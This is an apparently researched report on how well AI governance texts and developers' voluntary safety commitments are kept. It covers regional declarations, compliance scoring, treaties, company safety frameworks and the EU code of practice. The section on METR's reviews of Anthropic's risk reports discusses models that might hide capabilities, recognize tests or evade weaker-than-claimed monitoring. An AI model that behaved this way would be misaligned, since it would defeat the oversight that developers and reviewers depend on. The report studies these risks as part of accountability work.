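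Nigeria began working on AI policy years before the AU approved its text, so that approval cannot have started the process. The government opened a national center for AI and robotics in 2020, and in 2022 its technology agency asked the public to contribute to a national AI policy. In April 2024 the ministry responsible brought together more than a hundred experts to draft a strategy, and the draft appeared that August, only weeks after the AU's text. Nigeria would almost certainly have had a strategy without the AU's text, though ideas may have passed in both directions, since the AU was consulting governments and experts while Nigeria was drafting.

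The AU text may have mattered more for countries that began later, such as Lesotho. A small ministry can copy the text's structure and use it to ask donors for help. Testing this would require comparing drafts and asking officials what they used.

Adopting a strategy is also easier than carrying it out. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa*, which draws on a workshop in Nairobi with senior officials from 12 countries, found that most African countries still had no national strategy and that those with one struggled to put it into practice. Yilma and Wodajo, who study African technology law, find that only a few states have turned their strategies into legislation or other concrete measures. The programs of action under the African Peer Review Mechanism had the same weakness, and in both cases a government could satisfy the regional body by producing a document.

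### Latin America and Chile's bill

Three of Latin America's most advanced efforts to regulate AI began in the six months before the Santiago Declaration of October 2023. Members of Chile's Congress introduced a bill in April, the president of Brazil's Senate introduced one in May, and Peru enacted a law in July. The timing is more likely due to a common cause than to regional influence, because the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the EU's negotiations over its AI Act had drawn parliaments' attention to AI around the world.

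Chile organized the summit and led the working group, so it had the strongest reason to live up to the text. It adopted a national AI policy in 2021. It was the first country to complete UNESCO's assessment of readiness to govern AI, which grew out of a non-binding recommendation its members adopted in 2021. In May 2024 the government updated the policy and sent Congress its own AI bill, which sorts systems by risk much as the EU does. The Chamber of Deputies passed a bill in 2025 and sent it to the Senate. Separately, Chile's public purchasing agency had been working with a university laboratory on standard tender terms for algorithms since before the summit.

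A government preparing these measures would naturally host a summit on AI. Chile's measures therefore match the Declaration, as Singapore's match the ASEAN Guide, because the state that leads the drafting tends to write down what it already intends to do. If voluntary principles influenced Chile, the UNESCO recommendation is more likely to have done so than the Declaration, since officials had worked through its assessment before they revised the policy.

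In Brazil, a committee of jurists prepared the Senate's text of the AI bill in 2022, and the Senate passed the bill in December 2024. The Chamber of Deputies had not voted on it by the end of 2025. Brazil's government was represented at the Montevideo summit, but this had no visible effect on the Chamber's pace. Peru issued the detailed rules for its AI law in September 2025, more than two years after passing it.

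The clearest result of the Santiago Declaration is that ministers have kept meeting. In the *Montevideo Declaration* (2024), they called the Santiago summit a milestone and built on its work. Delegations from more than 20 countries met in Santo Domingo in June 2026 and agreed to create a regional group of specialists on disinformation and AI, according to *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap*, a SciDev.Net report. The new roadmap covers regulation, the future of work, vulnerable groups, the environment and infrastructure. The previous one expired at the end of 2025, so the region had none for the first half of 2026, and apparently nobody treated this as a breach.

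### How outsiders score governments

The OECD AI Principles are the closest thing governments have to a common AI standard. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted them in 2019 as a non-binding recommendation and revised them in 2024. They consist of five principles for trustworthy AI, including transparency, safety and accountability, and five recommendations to governments in areas such as research and skills. By the 2024 revision, 47 governments, counting the EU as one, had endorsed them, including several non-members such as Brazil, Egypt and Singapore.

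Two groups publish scores relevant to such promises. The older series comes from the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, which checks whether the G7's seven large democracies and the EU keep the promises their leaders make at annual summits. Its volunteers give each member +1 for full compliance with a commitment, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failure. They average the eight scores and convert the average into a percentage by adding 1, dividing by 2 and multiplying by 100.

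The G7 Research Group gave a wildfire commitment from the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, an average score of +0.38, which converts to 69 percent. A critical minerals commitment scored −0.38, or 31 percent. These percentages are easy to misread because a commitment scores 50 percent if all eight members do part of what they promised and none does all of it.

*G7 France*, a volume published for the 2026 summit in Évian, gives average compliance of 74 percent across 22 commitments on digital technology, AI and quantum computing combined, slightly below the G7's average of 78 percent for all subjects. Commitments made in 2024 scored 94 percent, and six made in 2025 had reached 83 percent by that December. The United Kingdom led with 90 percent. The 74 percent average conflicts with the volume's yearly scores, because the worst year scored 72 percent and three years scored 94 percent or more,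 which would make the average across 22 commitments higher than 74 percent.

The 83 percent for 2025 is based on 48 scores, six for each of the eight members. Full compliance in 32 cases and partial compliance in the other 16 would produce that figure, but so would full compliance in 40 cases and complete failure in eight. Finding out whether any government ignored its promises therefore requires looking at the individual scores.

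The choice of which commitments to assess matters even more. G7 leaders made a record 70 commitments on technology in 2025, and just over 67 percent of them, or about 47, concerned AI, according to Scott's *G7 France*. The group assessed only six of the 70, and those six may be easier or harder to meet than the rest. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Interim Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen 2026) covered actions between 18 June and 28 December 2025. A program that a government had planned for years would count if it started in that window, so the score cannot show whether a commitment caused the action.

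Much of what the G7 promised on AI in 2025 also required no restraint. The leaders' statement, "AI for Prosperity", was largely about helping companies and public services adopt the technology, so a government that wants more AI can comply by doing what it already wanted to do. Britain's lead is consistent with this, since it still has no dedicated AI law. The scores are most useful for comparing members on the same promise and for spotting those that did nothing. Others can check the method in the G7 Research Group's *G7/8 Compliance Studies* archive, which includes the coding manual, and the group invites them to send missing evidence.

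The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research organization in Washington, covers far more countries in its annual index, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*. Its researchers answer about a dozen questions on each country and give a full point for yes, half a point for partly and nothing for no. They assess whether the government has endorsed the OECD AI Principles and, separately, whether it is implementing them. Other questions cover public participation, independent oversight of AI, a legal right to an explanation of automated decisions, and support for UNESCO's recommendation and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

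The index therefore counts endorsements and actions together. A government earns three points for endorsing the OECD Principles, the UNESCO recommendation and the Universal Declaration, even if it changes nothing, and the same three for creating an independent regulator, holding a real public consultation and passing a right to explanation. Most countries endorse the Universal Declaration, so that question hardly separates them. Whether a government is "implementing" broad principles is also a matter of judgment, and Shelton's warning about vague promises applies. The index is a reasonable guide to which countries have built institutions if readers look at the questions about institutions separately. It does not estimate what a country would have done without the OECD text.

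The OECD's work on AI has had a clearer effect on law than on any score. In 2023 the organization revised its definition of an AI system. The Council of Europe's AI treaty repeats that definition almost word for word, and the EU adapted it for the AI Act. This is what the coordination explanation predicts for a voluntary text. Drafters needed a definition, and sharing one made their laws easier to compare. No government lost anything by accepting the OECD's definition, and adopting it did not oblige anyone to regulate.

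### The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the talks that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The first signatories were six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the talks, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

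Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to the list but drops Sakana AI, a Japanese developer. The wording also differs between official versions. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) does not mention it in the corresponding passage. The Canadian version also notes that the text remains open to new signatories.

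Some of the promises are specific enough to check. Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down a model within their control, including during training and internal use. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository for them. Governments commit to confidential channels for whistleblowers. But the text has no deadlines and makes nobody responsible for checking compliance, so a signatory without a repository a year from now could still truthfully say it is working on one.

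The promise of outside testing is weaker. Developers support independent evaluation where appropriate, proportionate to the risk and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company can comply without changing what it does. The signatories also promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, which adds little in countries without such standards. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text is too weak. The text also sets no common limit on acceptable risk.

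The Paris Call may still be useful as a reference point. Its text covers shutdown during internal use, and company heads signed it alongside heads of government, so journalists and parliaments can quote it to them. Whether that pressure works on developers depends on how they responded to earlier pledges.

On 30 November 2026 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which the United Kingdom would seek during its 2027 presidency of the G20. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails: humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks; and the public should be confident that AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security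 Institute, a government body that tests models, is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.

The four guardrails are aims, and only the second and third could easily become testable duties. Much depends on the institute's standards, because a reporting deadline or a list of required tests would give the Compact the precision that the Paris Call lacks. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the United States and China on board. Both countries belong to the G20, which is an advantage over the Paris format. But the G20 works by consensus, and a text acceptable to both Washington and Beijing will probably be less demanding. Downs and colleagues' point about depth applies, since Britain may have to choose between a demanding text without the two leading AI powers and an undemanding one with them.

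The Compact also affects British law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before introducing dedicated AI legislation, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. This order has some merit, since developers work across borders and a purely British rule could push some of them to release elsewhere first. It also resembles a pattern of voluntary commitments alongside delayed legislation. If the G20 talks drag on, companies in Britain could have neither an agreed standard nor a dedicated AI law to follow.

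### The Council of Europe's AI treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a binding treaty on AI, the Framework Convention, for signature in September 2024. By late October 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). They include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay, the only signatory from Latin America. Albania became the 21st in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

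Only the EU has ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention, on 15 May 2026. The Council of Europe says all G7 members have signed, but France, Germany and Italy are covered only through the EU's signature.

The treaty is not yet in force. Under Article 30, five signatories must ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The EU has ratified but is not a member state, so four more signatories must ratify, at least three of them member states. Even if they all did so in December 2026, the treaty would not take effect until 1 April 2027. The African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance took five years to enter into force, so two years is not unusually slow. But AI has changed a great deal in those two years, and a voluntary text such as the Paris Call took effect on the day its signatories announced it.

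The treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) obliges parties to protect human rights, privacy and equality in the use of AI, to manage risks, and to give people harmed by AI a way to complain to national authorities. Parties must apply it to public bodies and to private companies acting for them. For other companies, each party may either apply the treaty's principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The treaty does not cover national defense, parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security, and it mostly exempts research on systems not yet available for use. This research exemption could cover much of a developer's work before release, including internal tests of its most capable models.

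Most of the treaty's articles require parties to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government whose laws are already adequate doesn't have to do anything new. The EU has declared that it will apply the treaty to private companies through the AI Act, which it passed before signing the treaty. EU ratification will lead to almost complete compliance but change little within the EU.

Article 26 could require a larger change. Each party must have an independent body with the powers and resources to oversee compliance, and many signatories would have to create one or strengthen an existing regulator. Parties must also report on their measures within two years of joining, but they report to a conference of the parties, which decides the format of the reports and can only make recommendations. The treaty sets up no court, and a party can leave with about three months' notice, whereas Nicaragua had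 to wait two years to leave the OAS. By Shaffer and Pollack's broader definition of soft law, the treaty is fairly soft. If it changes conduct, it will mostly do so through the national bodies that Article 26 requires and the people who take complaints to them.

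## Developers' voluntary safety commitments since 2023

Several companies that signed the Paris Call in November 2026 had made similar promises before. Since 2023, developers have given written commitments to the White House and, at a summit in Seoul, to the British and South Korean governments. The G7 has also adopted a code of conduct for developers. Researchers have scored companies individually on the White House and Seoul commitments, so the record is more detailed than for any of the regional AI texts.

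### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed eight commitments with the Biden White House in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised to:

1. red-team their models, meaning that insiders and outsiders try to make them misbehave before release
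2. share information about risks with one another and with governments
3. protect the weights of unreleased models, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who copies them run it
4. reward outsiders who report flaws
5. help people recognize AI-generated audio and images
6. publish reports on what their models can and cannot do
7. research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
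8. use AI to help with society's greatest challenges

The July 2023 version of the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market, so a developer behind the leaders could release a new model that the commitments didn't cover. The September version instead covered models more powerful than the company's own best one. The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulation covered the same issues, but the White House didn't assign anyone to check whether they did.

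In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the text, and scored all 16 companies on each one. They used only what the companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024, excluding press reports and leaks. Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76 percent), and the whole team settled the rest.

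OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83 percent. Anthropic scored 80 percent, Google 77, Microsoft 73, and Amazon and Meta 67 each. None of the other ten scored above 53 percent, and Apple came last with 13. The published average is 52 percent. Other versions of the study give 53 or 54, partly because Palantir scores higher in the detailed score sheet than in the text.

The commitment on model weights had the lowest scores, and it shows how the method works. The researchers split it into three indicators.

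| Indicator | What the company had to show | Companies that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Secure storage | Security controls that protect the weights specifically | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Insider threats | A program to detect insider threats to its models or AI services | Anthropic |
| Restricted access | Only staff whose jobs require it can reach the weights | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |

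Sixteen companies with three indicators each make 48 possible points, and they earned eight, or 17 percent. Eleven companies scored zero. (The score sheet also gives Palantir all three points, which would raise the average to 23 percent.)

Anthropic missed the third point because its policy described tools for managing access without saying that they restricted access to weights. Cohere said that only employees who needed access to its cloud infrastructure had it, but Wang and colleagues did not count this as a statement about weights. Both companies may well have guarded their weights closely. Meta and Stability AI also scored zero, although they release the weights of their main models and the commitment covered only unreleased weights.

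### What the scores leave out

The study counts a company's silence about a commitment as failure to meet it. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven and still score badly. The problem is greatest for security, because a full public account of how a company protects its weights would help thieves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that at least one company had met each of the three indicators without apparent harm.

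Other scoring rules favored the companies. Those that made no audio or image models received all four points for the commitment on recognizing AI-generated content. Without these points, Anthropic's score falls from 80 to 77 percent and Cohere's from 43 to 35. Meta's work with child safety organizations earned it the point for protecting children, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. All 30 indicators count equally, and seven cover public reporting while three cover model weight security, so a company can offset points lost on security by publishing good documentation.

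Companies can easily meet vague commitments on paper. In July 2024 the news site Transformer reported in *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that Google, Microsoft and Meta ran "bug bounty" programs, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. These programs met the wording of the fourth White House commitment but excluded jailbreaks, the prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, said that even a program that excluded many problems with models arguably complied. Wang and colleagues later credited all three companies with including AI in their bounties.

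These results do not show whether the commitments changed what companies did, and the researchers do not claim that they do. They recommend that companies report within six months of making a commitment, partly to show whether they acted differently because of it. The available evidence suggests that many would have done much of this anyway. Every company described its models' capabilities, which also helps sell them, but none met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology, which brings in little money. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the September group, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the text better. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other companies.

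The commitments more plausibly influenced the sharing of non-public information with governments, which they had asked for and which companies had less commercial reason to do. But only two of the 16 signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, earned the point for it, by signing agreements in 2024 that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

These scores are now two years old. The closest thing to an update is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. It covers safety practice in general, so it cannot show whether compliance with the White House commitments has risen or fallen. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66, where an A is 4.0), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*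 (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The three leaders got their best grades for sharing information and their worst for existential safety, meaning their ability to keep control of much more capable systems.

The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of the graders share its concerns. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that four of the nine companies, including Mistral, did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral objected that the method penalizes developers who publish their models' weights and leave customers to add safety controls. Even so, the index has the same top three companies as Wang and colleagues' study, although that study ranked OpenAI first and Anthropic second.

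### Safety frameworks after the Seoul summit

The commitments that companies made in Seoul in May 2024 went further. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each company would publish a framework setting out the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The companies would also release the details before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Publishing a document takes little effort, but a developer that keeps a promise to stop building a model could lose its position in the market.

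Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul and four joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Twelve of the 20 have published a safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six that have not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung, the other two signatories, appear in neither group. In mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, to publish a framework. Mistral signed the Paris Call a few months later.

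The timing suggests that the Seoul deadline led several companies to publish safety frameworks earlier than they would have otherwise. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so they were promising something they already did. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and xAI published theirs in February 2025, most of them within days of the French summit, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed all six by March. Companies had other reasons to write such documents, including the EU's AI Act, but these do not explain why so many appeared that month. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign, had published no framework by the time of the study. This comparison is weak evidence, because five of the six signatories without a framework are Chinese or Emirati companies or, like Inflection, no longer compete at the frontier.

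The 12 frameworks that developers published were thin. Stelling and colleagues at the research organization SaferAI scored them against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Company | Overall score | Risk treatment | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 20% | 15% |
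| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 28% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 23% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 14% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 8% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 8% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 12% | 7% |

Risk treatment covers safeguards, and risk governance covers who decides and who checks. The low totals partly reflect a standard that the researchers call aspirational and that no AI company has tried to meet in full. Comparing companies with one another is fairer. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median of 18 percent, so much of the shortfall comes from choices that at least one competitor has made differently. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which may have raised G42's score. The study measures what companies wrote down, so a careful company with a short document can score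 lower than a careless one with a long document.

The commitments are weakest on their central promise, not to exceed an intolerable level of risk. All 12 companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, because they used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Without a clear limit, no one can show that a company has exceeded it. Most frameworks also let the company decide whether to pause, with phrases like "may consider". Under OpenAI's framework, the company's leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept remaining risks.

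Some frameworks also make a company's commitments depend on what its competitors do. Meta's threshold applied only if its model would "uniquely" make a catastrophic scenario possible. Anthropic's framework allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent safeguards had already created most of the risk. The Frontier Model Forum defends this flexibility, arguing that a company with fixed thresholds could lose ground to less careful competitors. But if every company may relax its safeguards when another does, the least careful company sets the standard for all. Downs and colleagues' tariff model has the same structure, except that AI developers have no agreed way to retaliate against a competitor that drops its safeguards.

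### Companies that weakened their frameworks

xAI and Google DeepMind both rewrote their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them. xAI's draft of February 2025 promised outside testing of its safeguards and immediate notice to law enforcement in an emergency. The final version of August said only that the company "may" do such things. The draft had also contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version dropped. In between, in July, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyberattack tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. It also released the model without the accompanying report that its framework had led people to expect.

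Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is broader than the earlier version but vaguer. The earlier version set a threshold for AI that sped up AI research substantially, for example to twice the pace of 2020 to 2024, while version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". Version 3.0 also replaced three named oversight councils with an "appropriate governance function" and allowed the company to justify a release by comparing its risk with that of competitors' models. It extended the framework to models that manipulate people and to models used only inside the company.

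In February 2026 Anthropic released version 3 of its policy, which dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The 34 percent in the table refers to the previous version. Unlike the other developers, Anthropic published a long explanation of the change. By summer 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause, in some cases by making them conditional on what competitors did. The graders described this as moving the goalposts.

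A company may abandon a rule because it has learned the rule was badly designed or because the rule has become inconvenient. Guzman and Meyer saw the same ambiguity in soft law between states. A published explanation helps outsiders tell which reason applies, and Anthropic's is better evidence of good faith than xAI's silent deletion. But companies weakened all their pause pledges in the same period, as models were becoming capable enough for a pause to matter. They gave up their clearest promises first, which fits Downs and colleagues' view of compliance better than Chayes and Chayes's.

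No company had to leave the Seoul commitments to change what it had promised, because each had written its own framework and could edit it. California and the European Union now attach legal duties to such frameworks, which makes further changes riskier for companies subject to those duties.

### The G7 code and the OECD's reporting scheme

The G7 adopted its code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, through the Hiroshima Process. The code has 11 commitments, including ones on risk management, technical standards and public reporting. Wang and colleagues note that companies signed the White House and Seoul texts individually but have not signed the G7 code. Nobody can therefore list the companies that are even morally bound by it.

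In February 2025, the OECD introduced a voluntary reporting process for the code. Companies answer a standard questionnaire about how they apply it, and the OECD publishes the answers without auditing them. Twenty organizations reported in the first round that spring, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese companies.

The scheme relies on self-reporting, like the progress reports that South Africa's government wrote for the African Peer Review Mechanism. Its advantage over the White House commitments is that every participant answers the same questions, which is roughly what Wang and colleagues recommended. A reader can compare how two companies describe their red-teaming, or see that one has skipped a question. But the companies with the least to show can choose not to report, and a false answer would stand unless someone outside the scheme exposed it.

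### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has gone beyond self-reporting by inviting METR to review its risk assessments, beginning with a trial in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) examined misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. They judged the risk that misalignment would contribute to a catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published METR's review alongside the report.

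The next review concerned Anthropic's February 2026 report, which argued that the company's models posed little catastrophic risk by automating AI research. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. It then issued an updated review, expecting Anthropic to make the revisions to the public report that the new review anticipated. The voluntary review apparently led Anthropic to change its public argument, but not its models.

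Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, makes four linked claims about misalignment. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and that the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm. It also argues that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that affects a model's conduct everywhere, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining harm. The report lists its own weaknesses, including the possibility that models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, and contains a review by the company's own model, Claude.

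METR published its assessment of that argument on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk had been low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

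Agreement that the risk is low because the models cannot do much harm becomes less meaningful as models become more capable, since that reason stops applying. The case for low risk would then have to rest on safeguards, and METR found that part of the case unconvincing.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any passage, but it redacted nothing. METR changed some wording after the company commented, but none of its conclusions. All 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside findings, so the critical review appeared because Anthropic chose to allow it. A government that joined the African Peer Review Mechanism had less control than Anthropic did, since it could delay the report but not rewrite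 it.

METR had much more access for its next review, which covered the automation of AI research. Anthropic shared a private version of its report and other internal data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on what was removed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold at which Anthropic's own policy calls for closer attention.

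Both reviews appeared more than three months after the mid-July date they assessed, so they could not have affected earlier decisions about those models. Anthropic also controls the standard that reviewers apply, and its August report lists changes to its policy, including updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Still, the reviews produced information that scores based on public documents could not. Under Wang and colleagues' method, a company earns the point for publishing a safety evaluation whether or not the evaluation would persuade an expert.

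### Declarations in the rules for models

All these commitments concern what companies do. An international declaration can affect a model's answers more directly if the developer uses its text in training, as Anthropic did in 2023 with the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

Anthropic trained its model Claude with a list of written principles it called a constitution. In the first stage, the model wrote an answer, criticized it against one of the principles and rewrote it, and Anthropic trained the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle, and Anthropic used those choices to reward Claude in further training. Anthropic adapted several principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. One favored the answer that most supported freedom, equality and a sense of brotherhood, which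 echoes the Declaration's first article. Others discouraged discrimination, torture and slavery. Anthropic took further principles from rules DeepMind had written for a chatbot. It also drew on Apple's terms of service, partly because the 1948 Declaration does not cover matters such as data privacy.

Shelton found that states complied relatively poorly with the Universal Declaration because it was vague. Vagueness is less of an obstacle in this kind of training, because the model applies the principle to thousands of particular answers and nobody has to agree on a general definition first. The developer also does not need any government's consent.

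It is unknown how much the Declaration changed Claude's behavior. The DeepMind rules also discouraged discrimination and harm, so a constitution without the human rights principles might have produced much the same model. A related experiment suggests that changing the source of the principles has a measurable but modest effect. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft a constitution, as Wang and colleagues mention in their scoring. Anthropic trained one model on the public's version and another on its own. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias on a standard test, and the two performed about equally well on language and mathematics.

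Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's main document on model behavior cites the Inter-American Democratic Charter, the African Union's rules or the ASEAN Declaration. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long document that explains in the company's own words how Claude should behave and why. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, refers to human rights in general terms. Developers have a reason to prefer a universal text because they sell the same model in every region. Most regional charters also set rules for governments and contain little that applies to conversations with users.

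The subjects overlap on one question, how to tell whether power is gained legitimately. Anthropic's 2026 constitution instructs Claude not to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power. Its tests of legitimacy include whether someone is gaining power by a fair process such as an election, or by fraud, coercion or getting around constitutional limits. The Lomé Declaration and the African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance define the breaches more precisely. A developer could adopt those definitions for its models now, including the ban on constitutional changes that keep a president in office, which the African Union has not enforced against its own members.

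## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

No authority can penalize a company for breaking the Seoul commitments. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, is also voluntary, but it describes how to meet legal duties. "General-purpose AI" is the EU's term for models that can do many different tasks, such as the language models behind chatbots. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets the duties for every company that puts such a model on the European market, whether or not the company signs the code.

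The EU's codes for online platforms existed for years before the Digital Services Act gave them legal weight. For general-purpose AI, the law came first, so companies could not hope to avoid it by signing the code.

### The duties and the three chapters

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to all "providers", meaning developers that put a model on the market under their own name. They must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a summary of their training content.

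Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A model usually qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations), according to *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026). The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk.

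Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC). They wrote three drafts and missed a target date of May 2025. The final code creates no duties beyond those in the AI Act, as the law firm Paul Weiss notes in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*.

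| Chapter | Who it is for | What signatories do |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | All providers | Fill in a standard form about each model and keep it up to date; give it to the authorities on request and the relevant parts to companies that build on the model |
| Copyright | All providers | Adopt a copyright policy; do not bypass paywalls when collecting data; respect machine-readable opt-outs; reduce the risk of infringing outputs; accept complaints |
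| Safety and security | Providers of models with systemic risk | Manage the risks of each model, step by step, and report to the AI Office |

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The main steps in the safety and security chapter are to:

1. write a safety and security framework and send it to the AI Office
2. identify each model's systemic risks, always including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation
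3. test the model for these risks and have independent evaluators test it too
4. define measurable levels of risk and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable
5. add safeguards, and protect the model's weights against outside thieves and insiders
6. give the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release
7. report serious incidents, within two to 15 days depending on their severity

Signatories can skip the independent evaluation if they cannot find qualified assessors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) considers the current shortage of assessors a possible constraint. Signatories can also choose their safeguards. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) lists examples such as cleaning the training data, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and opening access in stages.

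The fourth step addresses the lack of measurable risk limits that Stelling and colleagues found in the voluntary frameworks. A signatory has to define measurable levels but still decides where to set them. It sends its framework and model reports to the AI Office and has to publish only summaries, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether a company has set its levels strictly.

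### Who signed

About 26 companies had signed by the first list on 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The Commission's page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, names 21 full signatories. The large developers on the first list, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, still appear on the Commission's page, so the drop is among smaller firms. Anthropic and Cohere have also signed.

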